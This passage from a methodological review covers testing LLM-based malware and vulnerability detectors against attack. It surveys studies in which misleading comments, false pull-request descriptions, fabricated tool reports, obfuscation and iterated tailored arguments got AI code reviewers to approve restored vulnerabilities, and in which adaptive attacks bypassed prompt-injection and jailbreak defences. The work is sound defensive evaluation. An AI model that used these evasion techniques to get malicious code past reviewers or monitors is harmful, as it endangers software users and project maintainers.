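It is also sometimes realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the model. Gmail used a small neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's type, so that it could be sent to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published the same model, including its parameters, so anyone could test attacks on an exact copy. Nasr and colleagues found that changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases, and they got test malware past Gmail's whole detection system. They did not have to evade the scanner suited to the file, because Magika's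 error sent the file to a different one. This supports Grosse and colleagues' point about testing whole systems, but it weakens the claim that full-knowledge attacks are unrealistic.

Google then adopted a defence under which a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. That test assumed Google could keep some details of the new model secret, so the two success rates are for attackers with different knowledge. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make the model hard enough to fool that it was no longer the weakest part of the system, but they did not claim to make fooling it impossible.

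What an attacker can learn about an LLM analyser depends partly on whether its model is public. An attacker can download a public model and study it privately, even without knowing the tool's prompt. If the model is available only through the provider's service, the attacker may see just the tool's verdicts, and a test that grants full access to the parameters would represent an attacker with inside access.

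A company can learn what outsiders could do to its tool now by testing with the access it actually gives them. The test can also help it make product decisions, such as whether to show outsiders a full explanation of each rejection. Explanations help honest contributors fix their code, so the company would need to weigh that benefit against the higher attack success rate that Gong and colleagues measured.

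A test in which the attacker has full knowledge is more useful for deciding how far to rely on the tool. If a strong attacker can usually get malware cleared, the company should not skip its other checks after a "benign" verdict, even if no one has yet tried the attack. Feature-space tests are an easy way to find weaknesses early in development, but the developer needs working programs to find out whether an attacker could exploit those weaknesses.

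## Tests with attacks prepared in advance

The simplest way to test a tool under attack is to prepare a fixed set of attacks and run them all. Recent studies have tried this with misleading comments, false descriptions, false reports from other tools and obfuscated code.

### Comparing each sample with itself

In a *paired design*, the tester gives the tool each sample twice, once in its original form and once with the attack applied, using the same model, prompt and settings. Because both versions come from the same samples, a change in recall cannot come from applying the attack to samples that were already harder or easier to classify.

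A vulnerable sample can be caught both times, missed both times, caught only before the attack or caught only after it. Only the samples whose result changed say anything about the attack. If the attack does nothing, random variation should produce about as many gains as losses. *McNemar's test* calculates how surprising the observed split would be:

p = 2 × P(X ≤ the smaller of b and c)

Here b is the number of detections lost, c is the number gained, and X is the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. With one loss and five gains, p is 2 × 7/64, or 0.22. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of any effect.

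*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) gives an example of how an unpaired comparison can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 95% of 100 vulnerable samples without comments, and 100% of the first 30 of those samples when they had comments describing an invented security review. Comparing the two rates makes it look as if the comments improved detection, but the model had also caught all 30 without comments. Those 30 included no Java, the language with the lowest recall.

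The model's randomness can change verdicts even in a paired comparison, so a tester also needs to run the tool repeatedly on the original samples to measure how many verdicts change without any attack.

### Misleading comments in short samples

Thornton's main attack added comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code or that another system handled the risk. The 100 code samples were synthetic, typically 15 to 60 lines long, with one known flaw each. The 9,366 trials covered eight models and several styles of comment and prompt, and 417 trials ended in errors. The table compares results for bare code and the main attack under the standard prompt.

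| Model | Recall, bare code | Recall, misleading comments | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.00 |
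| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.46 |

Changes in the share of flaws missed ranged from a decrease of 5 percentage points to an increase of 4, and none was statistically significant. Across the eight models, the comments coincided with 48 lost detections and 53 gained ones.

This is good evidence that these comments had no large effect on these samples, but weaker evidence against a modest effect. Thornton treats a five-point rise in missed flaws as the threshold for practical importance, but even five losses and no gains among 100 samples would give a p-value of 0.063, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

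Small net changes can also hide many individual ones. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's result changed on 29 of the 100 samples, but each combination ran only once, so it is unclear how many of these changes the comments caused. Three models missed the same flaw when the misleading comment was present, and the average would matter little to an attacker trying to hide that flaw.

The scoring adds further uncertainty because a response counted as a detection if it contained any keyword from a list for that flaw. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because both conditions use the same keywords, but they may not, because a misleading comment can name the flaw it denies. A model that merely repeated the comment would get credit in the attacked version but not in the original. An audit of 14 responses to the more elaborate comments found one such echo, which is compatible with a true rate of up to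 about 21%. The study also had no harmless samples, so it did not measure false alarms.

Thornton explicitly excludes attackers who revise their comments against a known model, and attacks that combine comments with changes to the code. The results also cover only models available in February 2026, and the main commercial ones now have successors.

### Misleading comments in real scripts

Two months later, Cloudflare (2026) ran a similar experiment on real code, after finding such comments in scripts that were in use. Its researchers took 100 malicious or abusive scripts that customers had deployed on its network, and inserted between one and 1,000 comments claiming that the code was safe. They tested seven models, which they describe only as "frontier" or "non-frontier". They report 18,400 calls to the models, although testing seven models on 23 versions of each script would take only 16,100.

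The models flagged 67.3% of the unaltered scripts. They flagged 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and about 98% when comments made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that sparse comments are the most effective at keeping a script from being flagged.

These groups are not paired, however. Twenty comments make up a much smaller share of a very long script than of a short one, so the sparse group probably contains a disproportionate number of large files. The models missed most large files even without comments.

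| Script size | Scripts | Flagged, no comments | Flagged, 1 comment | Flagged, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Within each row, the comments changed the detection rate by at most about seven points, and sometimes raised it. The rate fell by more than 75 points between the smallest and largest scripts. The average over the seven models also barely changed, from 68% without comments to 67% with 20 comments. That average includes one non-frontier model that fell from 90% to 67%, while four of the other six flagged more scripts when comments were added. Comments can have a large effect on a particular model, but most of the apparent drop to 53.3% is probably due to file size.

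The comparison by size also uses different scripts. The largest context window in the test held 2.8 MB, so no model received any script over 3 MB in full. Truncation may have caused some of the misses by removing the malicious part. Cloudflare reports that models also overlooked malicious code that did fit when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it. To separate these effects, a tester could place one malicious script inside increasing amounts of harmless code and record each time whether the malicious lines reached the model.

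Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before analysis. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek Chat's recall was 93% with the misleading comments and 89% after their removal. But removing the comments recreates the bare code, on which the model had also scored 89%, and the four-point difference was not significant. Neither result settles the question, and deleting comments would not help with a script that is too long.

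### False descriptions of a code change

A pull request gives the attacker more room to explain a change. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed 150 real security fixes, restoring the original vulnerabilities. They presented each change with 15 kinds of false description. The false claims included that colleagues had already approved the change, that it fixed a bug, that it was needed for compatibility with other software, and that it only tidied the code.

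This produced 2,250 pull requests. Two inexpensive review agents, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, examined all of them, and Melo and colleagues kept the 1,062 that at least one approved. Eight agents then reviewed each remaining pull request once. They could search the project's code, and their instructions did not mention security.

Agents using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the pull requests under every kind of description. The weaker agents rejected fewer than 40% when the description claimed prior approval, a bug fix or a compatibility requirement, and about half when it presented the change as a tidy-up or a security improvement. An appeal to a customer emergency cut Grok Code Fast's rejection rate to 10%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash still rejected 80%.

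Melo and colleagues found that descriptions worked best when the agent could not check them. An agent can check the code to see whether a program's behaviour has changed, but it often cannot verify a claim about a decision made in another discussion. GLM-5 approved some code changes when their descriptions claimed prior approval, but rejected over 80% of the same changes under other descriptions. This suggests that it could often recognise the problem in the code. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the cases were selected for a failure in a single run, and some of those failures may have been due to chance.

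The experiment included no version with a neutral description, so its results can be used to compare false descriptions with each other but not to measure how much any of them lowered detection. The filtering weakens even that comparison, because it left each kind of description with a different mix of code changes. It also biases the results against Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, two of the eight agents tested, because it removed every pull request that both had rejected.

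An agent can reject a pull request without finding the vulnerability. On one class of memory error, Claude Opus 4.7 cited the security flaw as its reason for rejection in only 30% of the pull requests, and GPT-5.5 in 20%. The benchmark also cannot measure false alarms, because it contains no harmless pull requests.

### False reports from other tools

Developers often combine language models with *static analysis*, software that examines code without running it. In Thornton's study, giving the models static-analysis findings was the most effective defence, with a recall of 96.9%. Static-analysis tools make mistakes, but Thornton had chosen only flaws that they can detect, so the findings pointed to a real problem.

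In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when the findings are wrong. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations on 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. A purpose-built analyser produced notes about risky operations in each function, such as whether a check protects a memory access. Liu and Gao then fabricated two kinds of note, *false assurances* that a vulnerable function contained the missing check and *false alarms* that a patched function lacked a check it had.

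They compared each false note with a true note about the same operation, rather than with no note, because any note draws attention to a particular line. The difference in results therefore comes from whether the note is true.

False assurances lowered the recall of the model deepseek-chat from 75% to 64% on 83 vulnerable functions, with ten detections lost and one gained (p = 0.012). Recall fell significantly, by 13 to 19 points, for four of seven models added later. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 configurations. They raised the share of patched functions that deepseek-chat correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

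Accuracy can hide this kind of influence. A model that already flags nearly every function has little room to respond to a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true note)

The assurance shift uses vulnerable functions, and the alarm shift uses patched ones. Over the seven added models, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift averaged −0.06, so false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim and false alarms moved them slightly away. The researchers had predicted this in writing before running those models.

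The main reason does not seem to be that the model cannot check the notes. When asked to check each claim in a separate call, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. During ordinary audits, it disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. Checking the claims first and showing the model which ones the code contradicted raised its recall under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model, qwen-plus, improved by six points, which was not significant.

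All of the fabricated notes could be refuted by reading the function. A real tool's error may depend on code elsewhere and be harder to spot, so the effect in practice could be larger. True notes improved accuracy by only about two points, which suggests that adding a tool's reports can create a risk without much benefit.

### Obfuscated code

*Obfuscation* makes code harder to understand without changing what it does. In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) obfuscated 40 C functions from Devign, half labelled vulnerable and half safe. They used a compiler, the software that translates source code into a form a machine can run. It automatically changed the code in four ways, by rearranging its order, adding branches that never run, replacing simple operations with longer equivalents and splitting blocks of instructions. Three models judged each function three times, and the majority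 verdict counted.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, of 20 (before → after) | Safe functions flagged, of 20 (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 → 16 | 5 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 → 16 | 8 → 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 → 18 | 8 → 14 |

In Böke and Torka's results, obfuscation raised recall for two of the three models and lowered it by one function for the third, while false alarms rose sharply for all three. This mostly contradicts their statement that obfuscation led the models to label vulnerable functions as safe. An attacker who wanted a "safe" verdict would have gained almost nothing from obfuscation, but false alarms would have been a serious problem for a company that used such a tool on obfuscated commercial software.

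There were 20 functions of each kind, so one verdict changes a rate by five percentage points. Devign's labels are also unreliable. Böke and Torka do not make clear whether the "before" scores refer to the C source or to the compiler's internal form of the code. If they refer to the source, some of the change may come from the unfamiliar format. Newer models have replaced all three tested.

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 15 models, four programming languages and 19 obfuscation techniques. Every sample contained a vulnerability, and a model got credit only if it named the type. Obfuscation hid some flaws but revealed others that the models had missed, so the total number of detections changed little. The results for one model, DeepSeek-R1, depended heavily on the samples and the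 technique.

| Samples | Original | Comments deleted | Low-level code inserted | Virtualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity (smart contracts) | 78% | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| C | 29% | 35% | 28% | 5% |
| C++ | 24% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

*Virtualisation* replaces part of a program with instructions in an invented language and adds an interpreter to run them. It nearly eliminated detection in C and C++ but made little difference in the Solidity samples, which averaged 35 lines, compared with 256 for C and 172 for C++. GPT-4o obfuscated the programs, so anyone reusing the method would need to confirm that each rewritten program still works and still contains its flaw.

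### Why the results differ

Thornton's comments and the most effective descriptions in SEVRA-BENCH both cited approvals that the model could not check. The comments had almost no measurable effect, but the descriptions coincided with very low rejection rates in some agents. The difficulty of the samples may explain part of this difference, because a model that recognises an obvious flaw has less reason to rely on someone else's account of the code. Thornton's samples were short, and the commercial models caught about nine in ten of them, whereas Melo and colleagues had removed every pull request that both of their inexpensive agents rejected.

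The tasks also differed. Thornton asked models to find vulnerabilities, while Melo and colleagues asked for a general review ending in approval or rejection. Even within one task, a result for one prompt may not hold for another. Under Thornton's standard prompt, the five commercial models lost 14 detections when the misleading comments were present. They lost four with an added instruction not to trust comments, and ten with a prescribed step-by-step method. These counts are small and come from single runs.

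A model's behavior without an attack limits how much an attack can change it. On Liu and Gao's original functions, qwen-plus flagged most code whatever the notes said, and false assurances lowered its recall by only one point. On a later sample of functions, false assurances lowered its recall by 11 points. A tester who used only the original sample would have concluded that the model was resistant to the attack.

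The studies also made different comparisons. Thornton compared misleading comments with no comments, Liu and Gao compared false notes with true ones, and Melo and colleagues compared several false descriptions. A small effect in one study and a large effect in another can therefore both be correct.

### Clean accuracy and robustness

In *SoK*, a review of research on AI code security, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found little sign that the tool that did best on unaltered code also resisted attacks best. They tested six LLMs and the much smaller UniXcoder, which they had trained for the task, on C and C++ functions from BigVul. They then applied six fixed changes to the functions, including renaming variables and functions and adding code that only appeared to make an input safe.

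UniXcoder had the best F1 score on unaltered code, at about 0.85, and its accuracy changed by about 6% on average under attack. GPT-4o's accuracy changed least, by about 4%, although it scored no better than the other LLMs on unaltered code. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 changed most, by about 19%. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unaltered code and robustness "show little correlation".

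Seven models are too few to establish how weak the relationship is, and the clean F1 scores of the six LLMs all fell between 0.61 and 0.66, a range so narrow that even a real relationship would be hard to see. GPT-4o's apparent robustness is also doubtful. On four of the attacks, its accuracy fell by 6.3% in C and rose by 6.7% in C++, and the researchers attribute the result largely to poor accuracy on one group of samples before the attack. UniXcoder was trained on BigVul, so its high clean score may partly reflect cues specific to that dataset.

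Other studies give mixed evidence on whether models that are better at finding flaws are also more robust. Thornton found no significant effect in models whose recall on bare code ranged from 53% to 96%. In Li and colleagues' test, models trained to reason at length did better on the original code but were more sensitive to obfuscation. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best in SEVRA-BENCH, but without a neutral description for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether they resisted the descriptions better or were better at finding the flaws. These results are reason enough to measure robustness directly, even if a wider range of models turns out to show that the two abilities are related.

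### What fixed tests are good for

A fixed test works well for comparing tools because it gives every tool the same samples with the same changes. The comparison is fair only if the test's builders did not choose attacks because they succeeded against one of the tools. The test also needs harmless samples with the same changes, or the tool that flags samples most readily will score best.

Fixed tests are just as useful for *regression testing*, which means rerunning old tests after an update to check that nothing has got worse. A company that changes its model or prompt can replay a stored set of attacked samples and inspect each one that the old version caught but the new version misses. The flaw that three of Thornton's models missed would be a good candidate for such a set. These tests are easy to repeat and can reveal a problem even when the average score hasn't changed.

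A fixed test becomes less informative once developers use it to improve the tool. When Liu and Gao reworded assurances as claims to verify, recall under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to choose this method. On 66 other functions, recall rose only from 38% to 45%, and the increase was not significant. Publishing a test causes a similar problem because later models may be trained on its samples and attacks. Developers therefore need some attacks that they do not use for tuning.

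Failing a fixed test reveals a real weakness in the tool, provided the attacked sample still works and the failure is repeatable. Passing one, even if it is new and unpublished, shows only that the tool withstood the attacks in it. The tool may be robust, or the testers may have written attacks that did not suit it. Liu and Gao cite a study in which crude misleading descriptions sometimes raised a reviewer's suspicions, but repeated refinement hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities.

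## Tests in which the attacker responds to the tool

A fixed test measures how well a tool handles attacks written by someone who hasn't seen its output. Real attackers can often see that output. If a scanner flags their file or a reviewer rejects their pull request, they can change it and try again. An *adaptive test* lets a simulated attacker do the same.

### The test as a loop

Before the test starts, the tester fixes the model snapshot, the prompt and settings, the samples, the changes the attacker may make, the feedback the attacker receives and the query budget. The test then repeats a short cycle for each sample:

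1. The attacker submits a version of the sample and receives the permitted feedback.
2. If the tool has not given the wanted verdict, the attacker uses the feedback to prepare another version.
3. The cycle stops when the attacker gets the wanted verdict or exhausts the budget.
4. The tester checks each apparent success. The sample must contain only permitted changes and still do what the attacker needs. The tester also reruns the tool to see how often the verdict recurs.

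The result is a curve showing the share of samples that got past the tool after one attempt, two attempts and so on, along with the cost. A tool that lets through 30% of samples after two attempts is much weaker than one that lets through 30% after 500, but a single success rate would make them look the same.

The attacker can be a person, a search program or another language model. In some tests, the attacker practises on one set of samples and the tester measures success on a different set, to see whether the attacker has found a general weakness in the tool. The cycle above shows whether a determined attacker can get one particular sample past the tool.

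### Lessons from earlier classifiers

The principle of testing a defence against attacks adapted to it was well established in research on image classifiers before it reached language models. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) told developers to work out what attack could defeat their defence and then try it. Running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences. A claim of robustness means that no permitted attack works, so testing can disprove the claim but not prove it.

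Adaptive tests can still be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to nearly all. They bypassed all 13 defences they examined, although nearly all the developers had run adaptive tests. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

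The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, but no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion is weaker now that language models can use a description of a defence to revise an attack in response to the attack's results.

### Twelve defences for language models

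The next few studies tested general defences for language models, not malware analysers or vulnerability detectors. Some defences try to stop *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Others try to stop prompt injection in *agents*, which are language models that can use tools such as email. An attacker in these tests can usually write any text, whereas a malware author needs a program that still works. The success rates therefore do not predict how often malware would get past an LLM analyser, but the methods also apply to LLM analysers.

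In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate detector to filter out attacks, and two rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers used four classes of attacker, choosing for each defence the ones they thought most likely to work. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts. The fourth class was human attackers, more than 500 of whom competed for $20,000 in prizes.

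The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. Two defences based on training, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case. Attacks on a third, MetaSecAlign, had a reported success rate of 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks, but 96% when the attacker used search. Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret, was reported to miss almost no attacks, but the adaptive attacker bypassed it every time.

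For the other seven defences, the researchers ran the fixed attack from the AgentDojo benchmark and their own search attack on the same 80 cases. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. The table shows the attack success rates with two of the four models they tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
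| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested a new defence only on that model and attack would have reported an attack success rate of 0% whether or not the defence had any effect.

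The search results are also more mixed than the paper's overall conclusion that the defences failed. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 47% of cases with Spotlighting, compared with 75% without it, although Nasr and colleagues write that defences based on prompts made models no more robust. Part of that difference may be due to chance, since the search ran once per case and its results vary considerably between runs. PIGuard reduced the search's success against both models, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

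Knowledge of the defence also helped the attacker. Against MELON, which relies on a hidden second check, the search attack with Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

### Better attacks or more attempts

Several months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had found much the same in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, which tested eight defences on two small models with 100 test cases. Their attacker had full access to the model and the defence. Once the attacker adapted to each defence, more than 50% of attacks succeeded against every one.

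The benchmark's original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time against one of their agents, built on Llama 3 8B, when it had no defence. The rise from 9% to over 50% means that the original attacks were poor, not that adding defences made the agent weaker. To measure what a defence contributes, a tester also has to run the stronger attack on the undefended tool, as Nasr and colleagues did.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checked whether new attacks would work beyond the tasks used to develop them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of tasks and tested them on others. The strongest known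 attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three environments that the teams had not used for development.

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts as well as better information, and the extra attempts alone can raise the success rate. When CAISI repeated identical attacks 25 times on five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. To measure the effect of learning, a tester therefore needs a control attacker with the same number of attempts and no memory of earlier results.

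*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) included such a control. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked and defended against one another in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and retained information from earlier rounds, while the defender started each round without any. The table gives the attack success rate against each defender in 315 contests.

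| Defender | After the first round | After up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The control used three of the scenarios. With 15 attempts each, attackers that remembered their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without that memory won none. This is good evidence that learning mattered in those scenarios, but it does not show how much of the increase across all 21 scenarios came from learning.

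In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds, but only 17 of 54 against one with that memory. A package scanner that judges each upload separately resembles the defender without memory. It is worth testing directly whether keeping a record of rejected versions would help such a scanner.

Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful series of attacks and replayed them without changes. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the original defender but only 12% against the other two defenders. A fixed test made of attacks developed against one tool can therefore make another tool look robust.

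### Repeated attempts against code reviewers

The study that Liu and Gao cited for hiding 32 of 33 vulnerabilities provides direct evidence from code review. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 real projects and prepared changes that would restore them. Anthropic's Claude Code reviewed 17 of the changes, using each project's own instructions, and CodeRabbit, a commercial product, reviewed the other 16, all in private copies of the projects. The attacker could alter the pull request's description, the commit message and the code comments, but not what the code did.

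With a neutral description, the two reviewers approved four of the 33 changes. Fixed claims, such as assertions that the code was correct, produced only one new approval in 264 tests, and it did not recur in any of five further reviews. In one case, a misleading claim led Claude Code to reject a change that it had approved without the claim.

The researchers then had a language model write an argument tailored to each change. If the reviewer rejected the change, the model revised the text using the review, up to ten times. The table shows how many changes each reviewer approved at least once.

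| Attack | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) | Total (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| One tailored text | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| One tailored text, then ten fresh ones without feedback | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| One tailored text, then up to ten revisions with feedback | 17 | 15 | 32 |

The third row combines two of the study's results. The researchers ran that control only on changes that were eventually approved with the help of feedback, so the count includes the one remaining change as a failure.

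When the researchers submitted each approved version five more times, Claude Code approved it again in 76% of reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%. Each attempt at the attack cost less than $2 on average. The attacker practised on a private copy and would have sent only the final version to the real project, so a limit on submissions to the project would not have stopped the attacker from practising.

These results cover two reviewers, and in the Claude Code tests the attacker used the same model as the reviewer. Both reviewers may have changed since then. Two of the researchers checked that changes rewritten by a coding agent undid the original fix, which is a weaker test than running a working exploit.

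Removing the description, commit message and comments before review brought the number of approvals back down to four. But the researchers tested this defence by replaying attacks prepared against the undefended reviewers, so the attacks were not adapted to it. An attacker who knew about the defence could try changing the code instead. The tests also included no harmless pull requests, so it is unclear whether removing the text would cause more false alarms.

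### Does adaptation explain the difference?

Alexopoulos and colleagues succeeded with an attacker that adapted, while Thornton's fixed comments had no significant effect. Adaptation may not explain the difference, because Alexopoulos and colleagues also used real projects instead of short synthetic samples, required their reviewers to recommend approval or rejection, and let their attacker write a long argument as well as comments.

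The scores also measure different things. Thornton's models reviewed each version of a sample once, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues counted a success if any of up to 11 reviews ended in approval. The second method would count more successes even if the text had no effect, because reviewers are inconsistent. But this inconsistency was too small to explain the result. When the researchers resubmitted rejected changes with their neutral text, Claude Code approved 7 of 160 and CodeRabbit 11 of 130.

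The most useful comparison is within the code-review study, where the reviewers and vulnerabilities stayed the same. Fixed claims failed there too, so differences in tools and samples cannot fully explain the results. In successive rows of the table, tailoring the text to the change added 11 approvals, making ten more attempts without feedback added seven, and using feedback in those attempts added another ten. A better first attempt, extra chances and adaptation to the reviewer's responses were all important.

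This breakdown probably understates the value of feedback. None of the changes approved during the ten fresh attempts was approved in all five repeat reviews, so an attacker who needs a dependable result would gain more from revising. But the ten fresh texts all came from one prompt to one model, and a more varied set might have done better without feedback.

Not all adaptive attackers have success rates near 100%. Gong and colleagues' attacker succeeded on at most 44.0% of vulnerabilities. That study and the one that reported 97% used different reviewers, budgets and definitions of success, so the two figures cannot be used to tell which reviewer was stronger.

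### What a failed attack means

A failed attack does not prove that the tool is robust, even if the attack was adaptive. The attacker may have had too little skill, time or feedback. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because the tester made a correctable error in applying them.

A tester can check in several ways whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. The attack should work on a similar tool without the defence, and on tools already known to be weak. If it fails on those, its failure against the defended tool is not evidence that the defence works. The attack should also succeed more often when it is allowed to change the sample more. The tester should also plot the success rate against the number of attempts and check whether doubling the attempts changes it.

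By that last standard, the experiment by Jain and colleagues stopped too early, because the attackers' success rate was still rising after 15 rounds. Their figures are best read as success rates within 15 rounds. The search attack used by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but a search can get stuck even when a successful attack exists. In 29 scenarios that people also attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each.

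The reason an attack failed can also show how far the result generalizes. The single vulnerability that Alexopoulos and colleagues could not get approved contained a dangerous function call, which CodeRabbit flagged in every round whatever the text said. This failure suggests only that more rewriting of the text would probably not have helped. An attacker who could replace the call might still have succeeded.

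An attacking model can fail because its own safety measures make it refuse to write the attack, not because the tool stopped it. Jain and colleagues list this as a limit on what their benchmark can find. A tester should count these refusals separately and, if there are many, repeat the test with another model or with people. Otherwise, the refusals will look like robustness in the tool.

Using several independent attack teams reduces the risk that one team's blind spot will decide the result. The useful figure is the share of samples that at least one team got past the tool. If two teams each get 30 of 100 samples past the tool, and ten samples are in both sets, that share is 50%. Averaging the two teams' success rates, or reporting only the better one, would give 30%.

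Adding teams also adds attempts, so a fair comparison has to account for the extra attempts. Jain and colleagues report that three attacking models combined produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, but the combined group had three times as many contests. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the best attacker won 15 of 105 contests and the three together won 25 of 315. At the same rate, the best attacker would have won about 45 of 315. The result shows that more attempts find more attacks, but it is not evidence that using a variety of attackers does.

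### Human attackers and reproducibility

People are still useful attackers because they try things that automated methods miss, but their effort is hard to measure or repeat. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, hundreds of people together easily beat the search attack. Only three of them attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, compared with 69% for the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

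A larger competition had the same difficulty. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on 464 participants who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, so the rates might have been quite different without them.

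A low success rate per attempt can still mean many successful attacks. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 21,000, and a rate of 0.5% would mean around 100 successes. Successes also accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Organisers can make the results of such competitions more comparable. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and varied their order between participants, so that a model's reputation or place in the list would not attract extra attacks. Most models had a similar number of attackers. The team also released the test environment and plans regular rounds with new scenarios and models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are especially useful for testing models that already resist known attacks,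 since a fixed test can no longer distinguish between them.

Even a perfect record of the attacks may not be enough to reproduce a result, because companies often update models without saying so (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*). Saved transcripts at least let others check what happened.

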